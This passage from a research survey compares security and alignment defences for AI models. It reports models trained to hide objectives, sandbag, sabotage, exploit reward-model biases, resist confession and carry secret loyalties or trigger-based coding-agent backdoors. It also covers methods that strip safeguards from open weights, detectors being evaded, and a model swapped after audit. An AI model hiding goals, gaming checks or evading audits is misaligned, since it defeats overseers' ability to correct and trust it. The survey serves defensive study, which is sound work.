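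TAR and SEAM were both designed on the assumption that the attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that a pretrained model already contains a good deal of potentially harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only have to stop it refusing. They did this without any training, by editing the weights to suppress the internal signal behind refusals.

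The table shows their results for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. The two middle columns give the share of harmful requests that the model answered after the edit. In one, a request counts if any of 96 edited versions answered it. In the other, it counts only if a single version that the researchers chose in advance answered it.

| Defence | No attack | Any of 96 versions | One version | General knowledge test |
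|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 13% | 85% | Not reported | 68.0% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% | 58% | 63.0% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% | 6% | 47.4% |

SEAM offered little protection. TAR did much better, and an attacker limited to one edited version would have gained almost nothing on this set of requests. But TAR also lowered the model's score on the knowledge test by about 20 points, and it didn't resist the edit consistently. In another of the paper's experiments with TAR on the same Llama model, the edit succeeded on 83% of requests. TAR did reduce the success rate of a fine-tuning attack in that experiment, from 76.6% to 50.4%, while SEAM reduced it only to 73.4%.

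TAR's threat model gives the attacker unrestricted access to the weights, so it covers attacks other than fine-tuning, even though TAR was tested only against fine-tuning. Someone who wants a harmful model would probably try the easiest method first.

Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence called ART, which trains the model to withstand this kind of edit. It lowered the edit's success rate on the ordinary Llama model from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining ART with TAR brought the rates to 67% for the edit and 43% for fine-tuning. This is an improvement, but the researchers did not try to design an attack against ART.

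### What a safeguard costs to remove

Defenders can fairly reply that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so a defence shouldn't be rejected merely because somebody can break it. Rosati and colleagues define a viable defence as one that makes the attack take more training than the attacker has the resources to do. Qi, Wei and colleagues accept that the defences they broke may still make attacks harder for some attackers. They compare the problem to certifying safes. A buyer knows that a safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

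Most of these papers measure an attacker's effort in training steps, which is a poor unit because steps cost little. The longest attack by Zloczower and colleagues trained the model on 27,000 examples, counting repeats, of at most 512 tokens each, or less than 14 million tokens in total. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this attack would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations on a model with 8 billion parameters. One Nvidia H100 chip could do this in under two hours at a tenth of its rated speed, and renting one costs a few dollars an hour.

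TAR's threat model sensibly excludes anyone who could afford a significant fraction of the original pretraining. But Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly a million times as many as in that attack, and many attackers could afford an amount of training between the two.

The cost of computing also excludes most of an attacker's work, which is collecting suitable data and finding an attack that succeeds, a search that may involve many failures. A useful test would let the testers read about the defence first, record the skill, time and money they spent on the search, and report how harmful and how capable the best resulting model was. Casper and colleagues observe that designers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while other teams have found that the best defences resist several hundred.

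Making an attack expensive gives limited protection for two further reasons. An attacker who succeeds can upload the altered model, and everyone else then only needs to download it. And if removing one model's safeguards costs $1,000 but an equally capable model costs $50 to unlock, the first developer's work adds very little security.

Developers seldom publish tests of this kind. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that there is no public evidence of leading open-weight developers thoroughly evaluating what their models can do after the safeguards are removed. OpenAI's study of malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss, published a month later, was an exception.

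A fixed budget is more reasonable when the provider runs the training. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for fine-tuning APIs that adds a penalty to the customer's training to discourage harmful learning. The customer can't remove the penalty or extend the training without permission. On average, models trained with the penalty gave harmful answers about 5 to 11 percentage points less often than with six rival defences. But Liu and colleagues tested the defence on ordinary data mixed with set proportions of existing harmful examples, and a customer who knew about the penalty might write a training file to get around it.

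### Leaving the knowledge out

Kuo and colleagues conclude that a robust open-weight model would have to lack the harmful knowledge, since refusals only hide it. The most direct way to do this is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. An attacker who suppressed the model's refusals would then still have to find that material and train the model on it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an experiment of this kind on knowledge about biological weapons. The researchers used a multi-stage filter to remove text on related subjects, then pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This was more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. TAR, by contrast, had lowered accuracy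 on other subjects by about 10 points.

This is the most promising result of the group, and it is plausible, because fine-tuning can quickly uncover knowledge that a model already has but takes much longer to supply knowledge that it lacks. However, the 10,000-step figure comes from the filter's own designers, just as TAR's 5,000 came from its designers. The attack also still requires only modest computing. By the same rough calculation as before, training on 300 million tokens would take a single chip about a day and a half and cost perhaps a hundred dollars. Most attackers would have more trouble finding that much relevant text and knowing which of it to trust.

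Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help with models that are already public. A developer who discovers a gap in the filter may have to train a new model. Filtering also suits some harms better than others. Instructions for growing a pathogen are specialised enough to remove, but no filter could remove a model's ability to write persuasive letters to fraud victims without also removing its ability to write them to customers.

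Filtering pretraining data also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given later. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, and its own attack on the model included training it to browse the web.

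## Testing detection on models with planted behaviours

Testing an inspection is harder than testing a safeguard, which a developer can try to break. When auditors find nothing wrong with a model, either the model is sound or they have missed a flaw, and even a long inspection may not settle which.

To test detection tools, alignment researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, give it to investigators without telling them what the behaviour is, and see which tools uncover it. They call the model a "model organism", by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people, and they call the exercise an "auditing game".

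Alignment researchers worry most about a capable model that has picked up a goal of its own during training and conceals it. They have no naturally occurring example whose true goal is known, so they plant a goal in a model and check investigators' findings against it. Security researchers plant flaws for a similar reason. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme, describes testing detectors on batches that mixed clean models with deliberately backdoored ones.

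### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, with four teams of people. The model's hidden objective was to exploit whatever biases it believed its reward model had, without revealing that it was doing so. A reward model scores a model's answers during training, and a biased one gives higher scores for features that people don't value.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* describes the three stages of the original training. The original team first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases, such as favouring film recommendations or numbers with needless decimal places. Next, they fine-tuned it on answers written under special instructions, and used reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases and hide its objective.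 Finally, they trained it to resist attempts to extract a confession.

The second stage left out a few of the biases, but the rebuilt model exploited those too, even though they had appeared only in the documents. Learning a list of separate habits would not explain this, so it is fair evidence that the model had learned something closer to a general aim of getting high scores.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. One technique that helped was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into features. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active.

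Prompting was less productive. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2% of samples revealed something about the biases. Having it continue a third-person description of an assistant raised this to 11.4%. Neither method worked on the rebuilt model. One internal feature became active wherever that model exploited a bias, but in the original Llama it responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. The replication team is unsure whether finding this feature would have led a team to the answer.

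### Automated auditors

People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few expert auditors for a large sample. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, describes three AI agents that researchers can run from scratch as many times as they like.

One agent played the 2025 game using chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. It found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to stick to its early theories. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. But Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

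The second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher specified, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and added two benign models. Petri, an automated auditor, generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results.

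The researcher classified all five models correctly. Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, even though the other two weren't trying to hide. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but Petri's summary of thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, left this evidence out.

### AuditBench

When a detection tool has been tested on only a few models with planted behaviours, it is hard to tell whether it works in general or happens to suit one flaw. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, with four versions of each, for a total of 56 models. They also released smaller models based on Qwen 3 14B.

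Some of the behaviours, such as flattering the user or becoming ever more peppy, show up in ordinary conversation. Others surface rarely. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another is sceptical about AI regulation when specific legislation comes up, a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and a fourth invents citations on AI safety.

The four versions combine two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of training against confession. The researchers trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing the model as behaving this way. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected the prompts that led to confessions and used them to train the models not to confess.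 The milder method trained the models on rewritten answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stricter method, called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of bad answers, and it reduced confessions further.

An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The agent could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the set-ups it had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and a judge model counted the investigation as a success if any of them captured the planted behaviour.

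Three of the tools change how the agent samples text. Prefilling lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue plain text outside the chat format. In the assisted versions, a second model generates varied prompts and runs them all.

| Extra tool | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
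| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None, only chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling without assistance | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri's transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity. Steering toward honesty did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these.

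The five tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents and given the milder protection against confession. On models with the stricter protection, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points.

How a model was trained affected the agent's success rate about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, which had been trained on conversations and had the stricter protection. In the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

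Some tools found relevant evidence that the agent failed to use. For the model that grows more peppy, Petri's summaries directly described the rising enthusiasm, but the agent mistook this for flattery. The agent also never tried unassisted text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. A stronger agent might make fewer such mistakes, which could change the ranking of tools.

The scoring is also generous, because an auditor with ten theories would still have to decide which one to act on. All 56 models have a planted behaviour and the agent knows it is looking for one, so these success rates don't measure how often it would report one in a model that has none.

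### Auditing for a narrow secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. AuditBench includes a mild example, the model that favours Russia. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a more dangerous and selective case. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when the user already held certain views. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't.

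They then measured what black-box auditors, who can prompt a model but not look inside it, would detect at different levels of prior knowledge. The table gives the best result from any of five prompting techniques on any of the three models.

| What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates the loyalty | 0% |
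| The politician, but not the condition | 17% |

Each rate is based on only 30 answers. A technique that revealed the loyalty 10% of the time would still find nothing in about 4% of such tests. But every technique scored zero on every model at the first three levels, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

Petri did no better at those levels. When Lamerton and Roger gave it both the politician and the condition, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its audits of the trained models. Yet the smallest ordinary Qwen model, with no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits. An auditor who suspects a particular politician therefore needs a baseline. In one such comparison on the middle-sized model, prompts naming the true politician produced the behaviour in 18% of cases, against 4% to 8% for four other politicians.

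Inspecting the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how concerning each conversation was in random samples of 100. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of three was. These are small numbers, but one poisoned conversation is enough to start an investigation. The bookshop's provider could run this check because it holds the uploaded file, but someone who bought the finished model could not. Lamerton and Roger did not test tools that examine the model's internals.

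### What a planted backdoor is evidence of

A security researcher could reasonably describe the loyal model as an ordinary backdoored model, because somebody planted the behaviour, a condition triggers it, and the model otherwise behaves normally. Reese and colleagues list the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues among backdoor attacks on language models.

The TrojAI report also notes that some planted behaviours have persisted through standard safety training. Security researchers read this as a warning about models from untrusted suppliers. Alignment researchers read it as evidence that if a model acquired a goal nobody had planted, further training might fail to remove it.

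The security inference requires that a real attacker could plant the flaw with the access and budget they would have. An attacker who supplied Lamerton and Roger's training data, for instance, would have to get it past whoever checks the file. The flaw needn't resemble one that arises naturally, because the defender is worried about planted flaws.

The alignment inference also assumes that ordinary training can produce such a goal. A planted model cannot establish this, because researchers put the goal there. The inference further assumes that a natural goal would resemble the planted one in the relevant respects, which for a claim about detection means leaving similar traces for the tools to find.

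Alignment researchers can reply that some of these models do more than give a fixed response to a fixed cue. The rebuilt model from the 2025 game exploited biases that its later training had left out. Lamerton and Roger also trained a fixed-phrase backdoor for comparison. The model learned it from fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty took a training file of about 60,000 examples. They attribute the difference to the complexity of the behaviour. This is a good reason to study such models separately from simple backdoors, but it doesn't make them evidence that a goal would arise unprompted.

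Training can, however, produce hidden conditional behaviour without a saboteur. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", weaknesses that models develop by learning misleading shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass. The model that gave bad advice when users mentioned fishing also had a trigger nobody chose. Neither case involved a model concealing a goal.

### Are natural flaws easier or harder to find?

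Suppose one model in ten has a hidden flaw, and an audit catches a share s of the flawed models and never accuses a sound one. After a clean result, the chance that the model is flawed is

0.1(1 − s) / (1 − 0.1s).

If a model has a 10% chance of being flawed, passing an audit that catches 80% of flaws lowers that chance to about 2%, while passing one that catches 20% lowers it only to about 8%. Auditing games measure the detection rate for planted flaws, but a developer worried about natural flaws needs the rate for those, which could be higher or lower.

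Planted flaws may be easier to find because training on a narrow dataset can leave obvious traces inside a model. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the versions of a quirk appeared about equally often, but the success of interpretability tools still varied widely. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the developer's own preference training, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise.

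Crude training can also make a flaw harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* using the logit lens, which shows what words a model's inner layers would predict. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some models with planted behaviours had lost so much ability that they repeated themselves in ordinary chat. Wang and colleagues list AuditBench among the studies that reported only how often the planted behaviour appears, although AuditBench's appendix also checks whether its models still follow instructions.

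A more direct approach is to try a tool on flaws that nobody planted. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, did this with a method that trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while updating only a small, random part of its trainable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily. Their measure is

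R = e(p) / e(1),

where e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a fraction p of the parameters, and e(1) is the same after training all of them.

Their natural example was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it has no way to run any. The researchers' ordinary test prompts did not trigger this behaviour, and another team had needed a large automated search to find prompts that did. With 5% of the parameters trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for two that the same search had not found in the model, angrily lashing out and recommending hard drugs.

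The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen model they were based on, so in this case one tool worked on both planted and natural flaws. The auditor still has to guess the behaviour, though not the situation that brings it out. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and a false claim to have run code is very different from a concealed goal.

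*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports less encouraging results for a detector that trains a reference model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two diverge. The signal was strong for all eight planted backdoors but much weaker for political censorship in two released Chinese models. The weaker signal may not be due to the censorship's natural origin, because censorship also differs from the backdoors in other ways. Haselhorst and colleagues add that a divergence cannot show whether anybody intended the behaviour.

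### Opponents who know the audit

In most of these tests, nobody designed the model to defeat the investigators' tools. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteur models to hide. AuditBench's models resist one kind of investigation, requests for a confession, so the benchmark is a partial version of the adaptive attacks that security researchers expect. The critics of Introspection Adapters did tailor a model to a published detector, but not in a blind game.

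*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind game run by the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during tests. A red team trained five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and a blue team had to identify the ones that were sandbagging. The red team could design the models and choose the tests to beat the blue team.

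In a trial game, the red team made only a token effort, and reading transcripts and varying the prompts mostly worked. In the final game, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly after 160 person-hours. It missed a sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models, which the red team had given odd but harmless habits. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

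One technique, fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question, did restore the full ability of every sandbagging model. It also improved some benign models, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for removal.

They also warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate. Models trained directly to underperform may be harder to catch than natural sandbaggers, because they don't need to reason about underperforming in text that an auditor could read. But a natural sandbagger could be harder to catch if it adapted to the investigation.

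Haselhorst and colleagues also tested their detector against an attacker who knows how it works and trains a backdoor to evade it. Without evasion training, the backdoor worked every time, and the detector ranked prompts on a closely related subject as the most suspicious of 518 groups. With evasion training, those prompts fell to between 9th and 86th place, but the backdoor worked only 13% to 48% of the time.

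The researchers' conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor is too strong. An attacker who gets many attempts might settle for a backdoor that works half the time, and a defender who read only the ten most suspicious groups would usually have missed that backdoor. The researchers call their analysis preliminary, and it covers one backdoor.

A model with its own goal might also evade detection by behaving well whenever it recognised an audit. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how easily Petri's audit transcripts can be told apart from real use. Giving Petri real instructions, tool descriptions and code raised its realism score from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so there was no sign that the models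 had behaved better in the earlier audits because those audits looked artificial.

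## What each community's defences leave out

Even an audit that caught every hidden behaviour would cover only the model that the auditors examined. If someone replaced that model before customers used it, the bookshop would be relying on a test of a different model. Preventing the replacement is ordinary security work, which better audits do not help with. Security researchers have a similar gap, because they can confirm that a file is the one the agency sent without learning what training on it will do.

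The table lists the remedies each community tends to propose. The second column is a rough judgement because both communities use some of the same remedies, such as data filtering.

| Remedy | Mostly proposed by | What it can do for the bookshop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data origins | Security | Identify who supplied each conversation | What the model learns from it |
| Signed models | Security | Confirm that a download is the file its publisher released | Whether the publisher tampered with it |
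| Access control | Security | Limit who can change data and weights | Mistakes by people with permission |
| Scans of downloaded models | Security | Flag familiar kinds of backdoor | Unfamiliar kinds |
| Incident response | Security | Trace, contain and repair an attack | Harm that nobody notices |
| Data filtering | Alignment | Remove visibly harmful examples | Harm from examples that look innocent |
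| Changes to training | Alignment | Make bad habits less likely to form or spread | Habits that reappear with unusual prompts |
| Audits | Alignment | Expose behaviour that auditors think to look for | Anything that changes after the audit |
| Inspection of internal activity | Alignment | Find signs that ordinary conversation doesn't reveal | Signs that nobody can yet interpret |

### A coding agent that runs a stranger's commands

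The security remedies suit a case that Microsoft researchers described in November 2026. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make a coding agent run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which three of the same researchers co-wrote, explains how to build such a checkpoint.

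A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that carries out the actions the model requests, such as searching files or running commands. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as an improved version. After that, the attacker has no control over the model and doesn't know who will download it or which harness it will run in. The trigger reaches the model later, in something the agent reads while working.

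Suppose the bookshop's engineer asks such an agent to list the unfinished jobs in the website's code, and one of the files contains the trigger. The agent searches the files and also runs a command that installs the attacker's program, but its reply mentions only the unfinished jobs.

Syros and colleagues planted this behaviour by taking records of an agent doing ordinary work, inserting the trigger into the result of one action and adding the attacker's command to the next. They could also include an untouched copy of each record, which taught the model to react to the trigger rather than to similar results in general. This fine-tuning made the models worse at programming, so the researchers then used reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks to restore their skill. In tests on two open-weight models and three harnesses, the backdoor worked up to 96.2% of the time. Some poisoned models scored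 higher on standard tests than the clean ones, so a buyer comparing scores would have had a reason to choose them.

Microsoft has also demonstrated a backdoor that requires no training. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), an attacker can plant one by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a model. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the researchers reused rarely active neurons to recognise a trigger, such as a change of date, and make the model output a command. Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique.

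The company recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it supposedly came from. Honest fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, whereas these edits make large changes in a few places. AI agents can often spot the edits, but the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos said that reliable detection requires the original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe. The comparison would probably be less useful against Syros and colleagues' backdoor, because they planted it by fine-tuning, which changes the weights broadly.

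Microsoft's other advice doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. Pogorelec reports that the company tells customers to give agents only the permissions they need, run the code they write in isolated environments, restrict their outgoing network traffic and have a person approve risky actions. A bookshop that did all this might never learn that its agent had a backdoor, but the attacker's command would probably fail.

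Alignment researchers could also help here, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning might catch this backdoor. The poisoned records included reasoning that mentioned the trigger and stated that the model would issue the command. When Syros and colleagues left out those sentences, the attack almost never worked. However, an attacker could look for less obvious wording.

### When a scanner raises a false alarm

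Buyers would prefer to scan a model before they install it. A virus scanner is little use because a backdoor is a learned response to a phrase, not malicious code (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models. According to The Hacker News (2026), it looks for three signs of how a trigger affects a model's internal behaviour, and its developers describe its false-alarm rate as low.

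How low the rate has to be depends on how rare backdoors are. Let b be the share of downloaded models that have one, d the share of those that the scanner flags, and f the share of clean models that it flags by mistake. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Only about one flagged model in 12 would have a backdoor. These figures are invented, since nobody knows how common backdoored models are. A large company could investigate 12 flagged models to find one backdoor, but the bookshop would probably choose another model.

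### What TrojAI learned about finding backdoors

IARPA's TrojAI programme began working on how to inspect finished models in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Research teams submitted detectors, and the programme's testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The tests began with image classifiers and later covered language models, game-playing agents and programs that detect malicious files.

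The programme did not initially cover finding poisoned training data. IARPA reasoned that many organisations get their models from someone else and never see the data. The same is true of anyone who downloads a coding agent.

Reese and colleagues report that the teams settled on two methods. In weight analysis, researchers train a detector to recognise statistical differences between the weights of backdoored and clean models. This is fast because the detector doesn't run the suspect model, but it became much less reliable on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to find an input that causes it. It was arguably more successful, especially as models grew, but it takes far more computing.

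Both methods could do very well under test conditions. The usual score was the area under the ROC curve, or AUC:

AUC = P(score of a backdoored model > score of a clean model),

where the two models are chosen at random and a tie counts as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In one round with large language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1.

But that round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When the testers later tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the score fell in the worst case to about the level of guessing. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, a similar change typically lowered the score by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result matters because an attacker may accept a backdoor that works only sometimes.

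Detectors also tended to overfit, learning the peculiarities of one round's models instead of something common to all backdoors. Methods that worked on images needed a lot more work to handle text. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which suggests that the teams were detecting different signs of a backdoor.

Attempts to look inside language models had mixed results. Reese and colleagues describe linear probes, simple classifiers that judge from a model's internal activity whether a backdoor is active. The median AUC across the backdoors was 0.993 when the testers used each probe on the model's best layer. But they had trained the probes on prompts that contained the real trigger, and a defender with such prompts would already know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped teams in the 2025 auditing game, did not reveal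 a feature that the testers could link to the backdoor.

IARPA extended the programme to repairing models in its second phase, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. The teams tried rejecting suspicious inputs, removing triggers from them, and retraining or pruning the model. These measures lowered the success rate of backdoors, but Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. They recommend layers of protection instead, including careful data sourcing, checks on a model's origin, input filters and continuous monitoring.

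TrojAI's final report lists reasoning models, agents and models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas the programme did not adequately cover. Syros and colleagues attacked reasoning models that work as agents, so TrojAI's best scores are a poor guide to whether its detectors would catch their backdoor.

### Secret loyalties in three situations

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published a rough research note in 2026 on how AI companies could prevent secret loyalties. The note covers an attacker who poisons the training of a company's most capable model. The attacker may be a foreign government, an employee, a misaligned AI system, or several of these together.

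Forethought is most concerned about three attacks: a loyalty that is always active, one that appears only after a password, and a password that removes all of a model's safeguards. It finds the last a lot less worrying than the other two, though perhaps much harder to defend against. It expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. A loyal model that did most of a company's research could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and whoever planted it could eventually use those successors to seize power.

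This is a much larger worry than a stolen password, but security terms can describe it. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the think tank IAPS, treats ideological bias, basic backdoors and secret loyalties as three kinds of "model subversion", itself a type of attack on a model's integrity.

Forethought compares three situations, which it calls Plans A, B and C. All three include audits, both by conversation and with tools that examine the model's internals.

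| Situation | Audits | Protection against swapped models | Tamper-proof record of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan B | Yes | Yes | No |
| Plan C | Yes | No | No |

Under Plan A, the company keeps a record of everything that went into training, in a form that nobody can secretly alter. The company can filter the data before training and search it again if an audit finds something odd. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, reading samples of the training data worked better than questioning the model. The record also forces an attacker to use data that looks innocent, because anything else might be found later.

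That may still be possible. Forethought describes an attacker who gets a copy of the model halfway through training. The attacker fine-tunes the copy to be loyal and calculates how its weights θ* now differ from the original weights θ. They then search for harmless-looking examples whose combined effect on the weights is about the same:

−η Σ ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ) ≈ θ* − θ,

where η is the learning rate and ∇ℓ(θ; xᵢ) is the gradient of the training loss on example xᵢ. Forethought proposes this as an experiment and does not report that anyone has done it. The idea is plausible, given that lists of numbers can pass on a fondness for owls. A company could respond by being especially careful with data that someone created during training, and using it only if it knows where the data came from.

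Under Plan B, the company knows that customers are using the model it audited but can't be sure what data the model was trained on, so auditors have to find the loyalty from the model alone. Forethought expects this to be insufficient in the long run and would use Plan B only until a company could adopt Plan A. It suggests giving auditors more computing power than the attacker, or letting them retrain the model after the attacker has finished. They could, for instance, plant ten passwords of their own, train the model to ignore them, and hope that it also learns to ignore the attacker's. TrojAI's experience with repairs is a reason for caution about retraining, since nobody could be certain that a repaired model was clean.

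Forethought's proposed experiments would satisfy most security researchers. One team settles on its defences, and another gets progressively more power, including the chance to practise against the audit, until it beats them. The defenders then study the winning attack and improve their defences. Forethought also suggests that companies might keep details of their filters and audits secret. Kerckhoffs would have objected to relying on secrecy, but it is a reasonable extra obstacle if the defence has already done well against a team that knew the details.

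### Swapping the audited model

Plan C has audits but nothing to stop an attacker replacing the model. Forethought suspects this is how the leading AI companies operate now. An attacker there can fine-tune a separate copy of the model to be loyal, wait for the original to pass its audit, and put the copy in its place, without needing to poison any training data or fool an auditor. They could also leave the weights alone and change the company's hidden instructions to the model.

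Let m be the chance that a poisoned model gets through the data checks and audits, and s the chance that a swap goes unnoticed. An attacker who can choose either route succeeds with probability

max(m, s).

Suppose s is 60%. If better audits reduce m from 50% to 1%, the attacker's chance of success stays at 60%, because they would have chosen the swap anyway. Machine-learning research on audits and filters can change only m. Forethought therefore calls Plan C purely an information security problem and would give it about 5% of further machine-learning research effort, compared with 55% for Plan B and 40% for Plan A, even though it considers the risk highest under Plan C.

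A company could, however, use a second model to monitor whichever model is running, including a substitute. But someone who could replace the main model might also be able to replace the monitor, so this protection also depends on controlling the files.

Established security practice can directly reduce s. The company computes a cryptographic hash of the audited weights, signs it, and sets up its servers to refuse any model with a different hash. This check suits finished models better than it suited web images, because nobody should be changing an audited model.

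A signature is only as reliable as the controls on who can sign. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers spread the Miasma worm in June 2026 by taking over the credentials of a software publisher's automated system and releasing malicious versions of 32 packages with genuine signatures. An attacker with similar access at an AI company could sign a disloyal model.

A signature also can't detect a fault that was there when the publisher signed. If the engineer downloads a backdoored coding agent from the person who built it, the hash will match. Chu describes the same limit for shared agent add-ons called "skills", where one malicious skill can spread to every system that installs it automatically and a hash check won't show what it does.

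### What the security measures don't count

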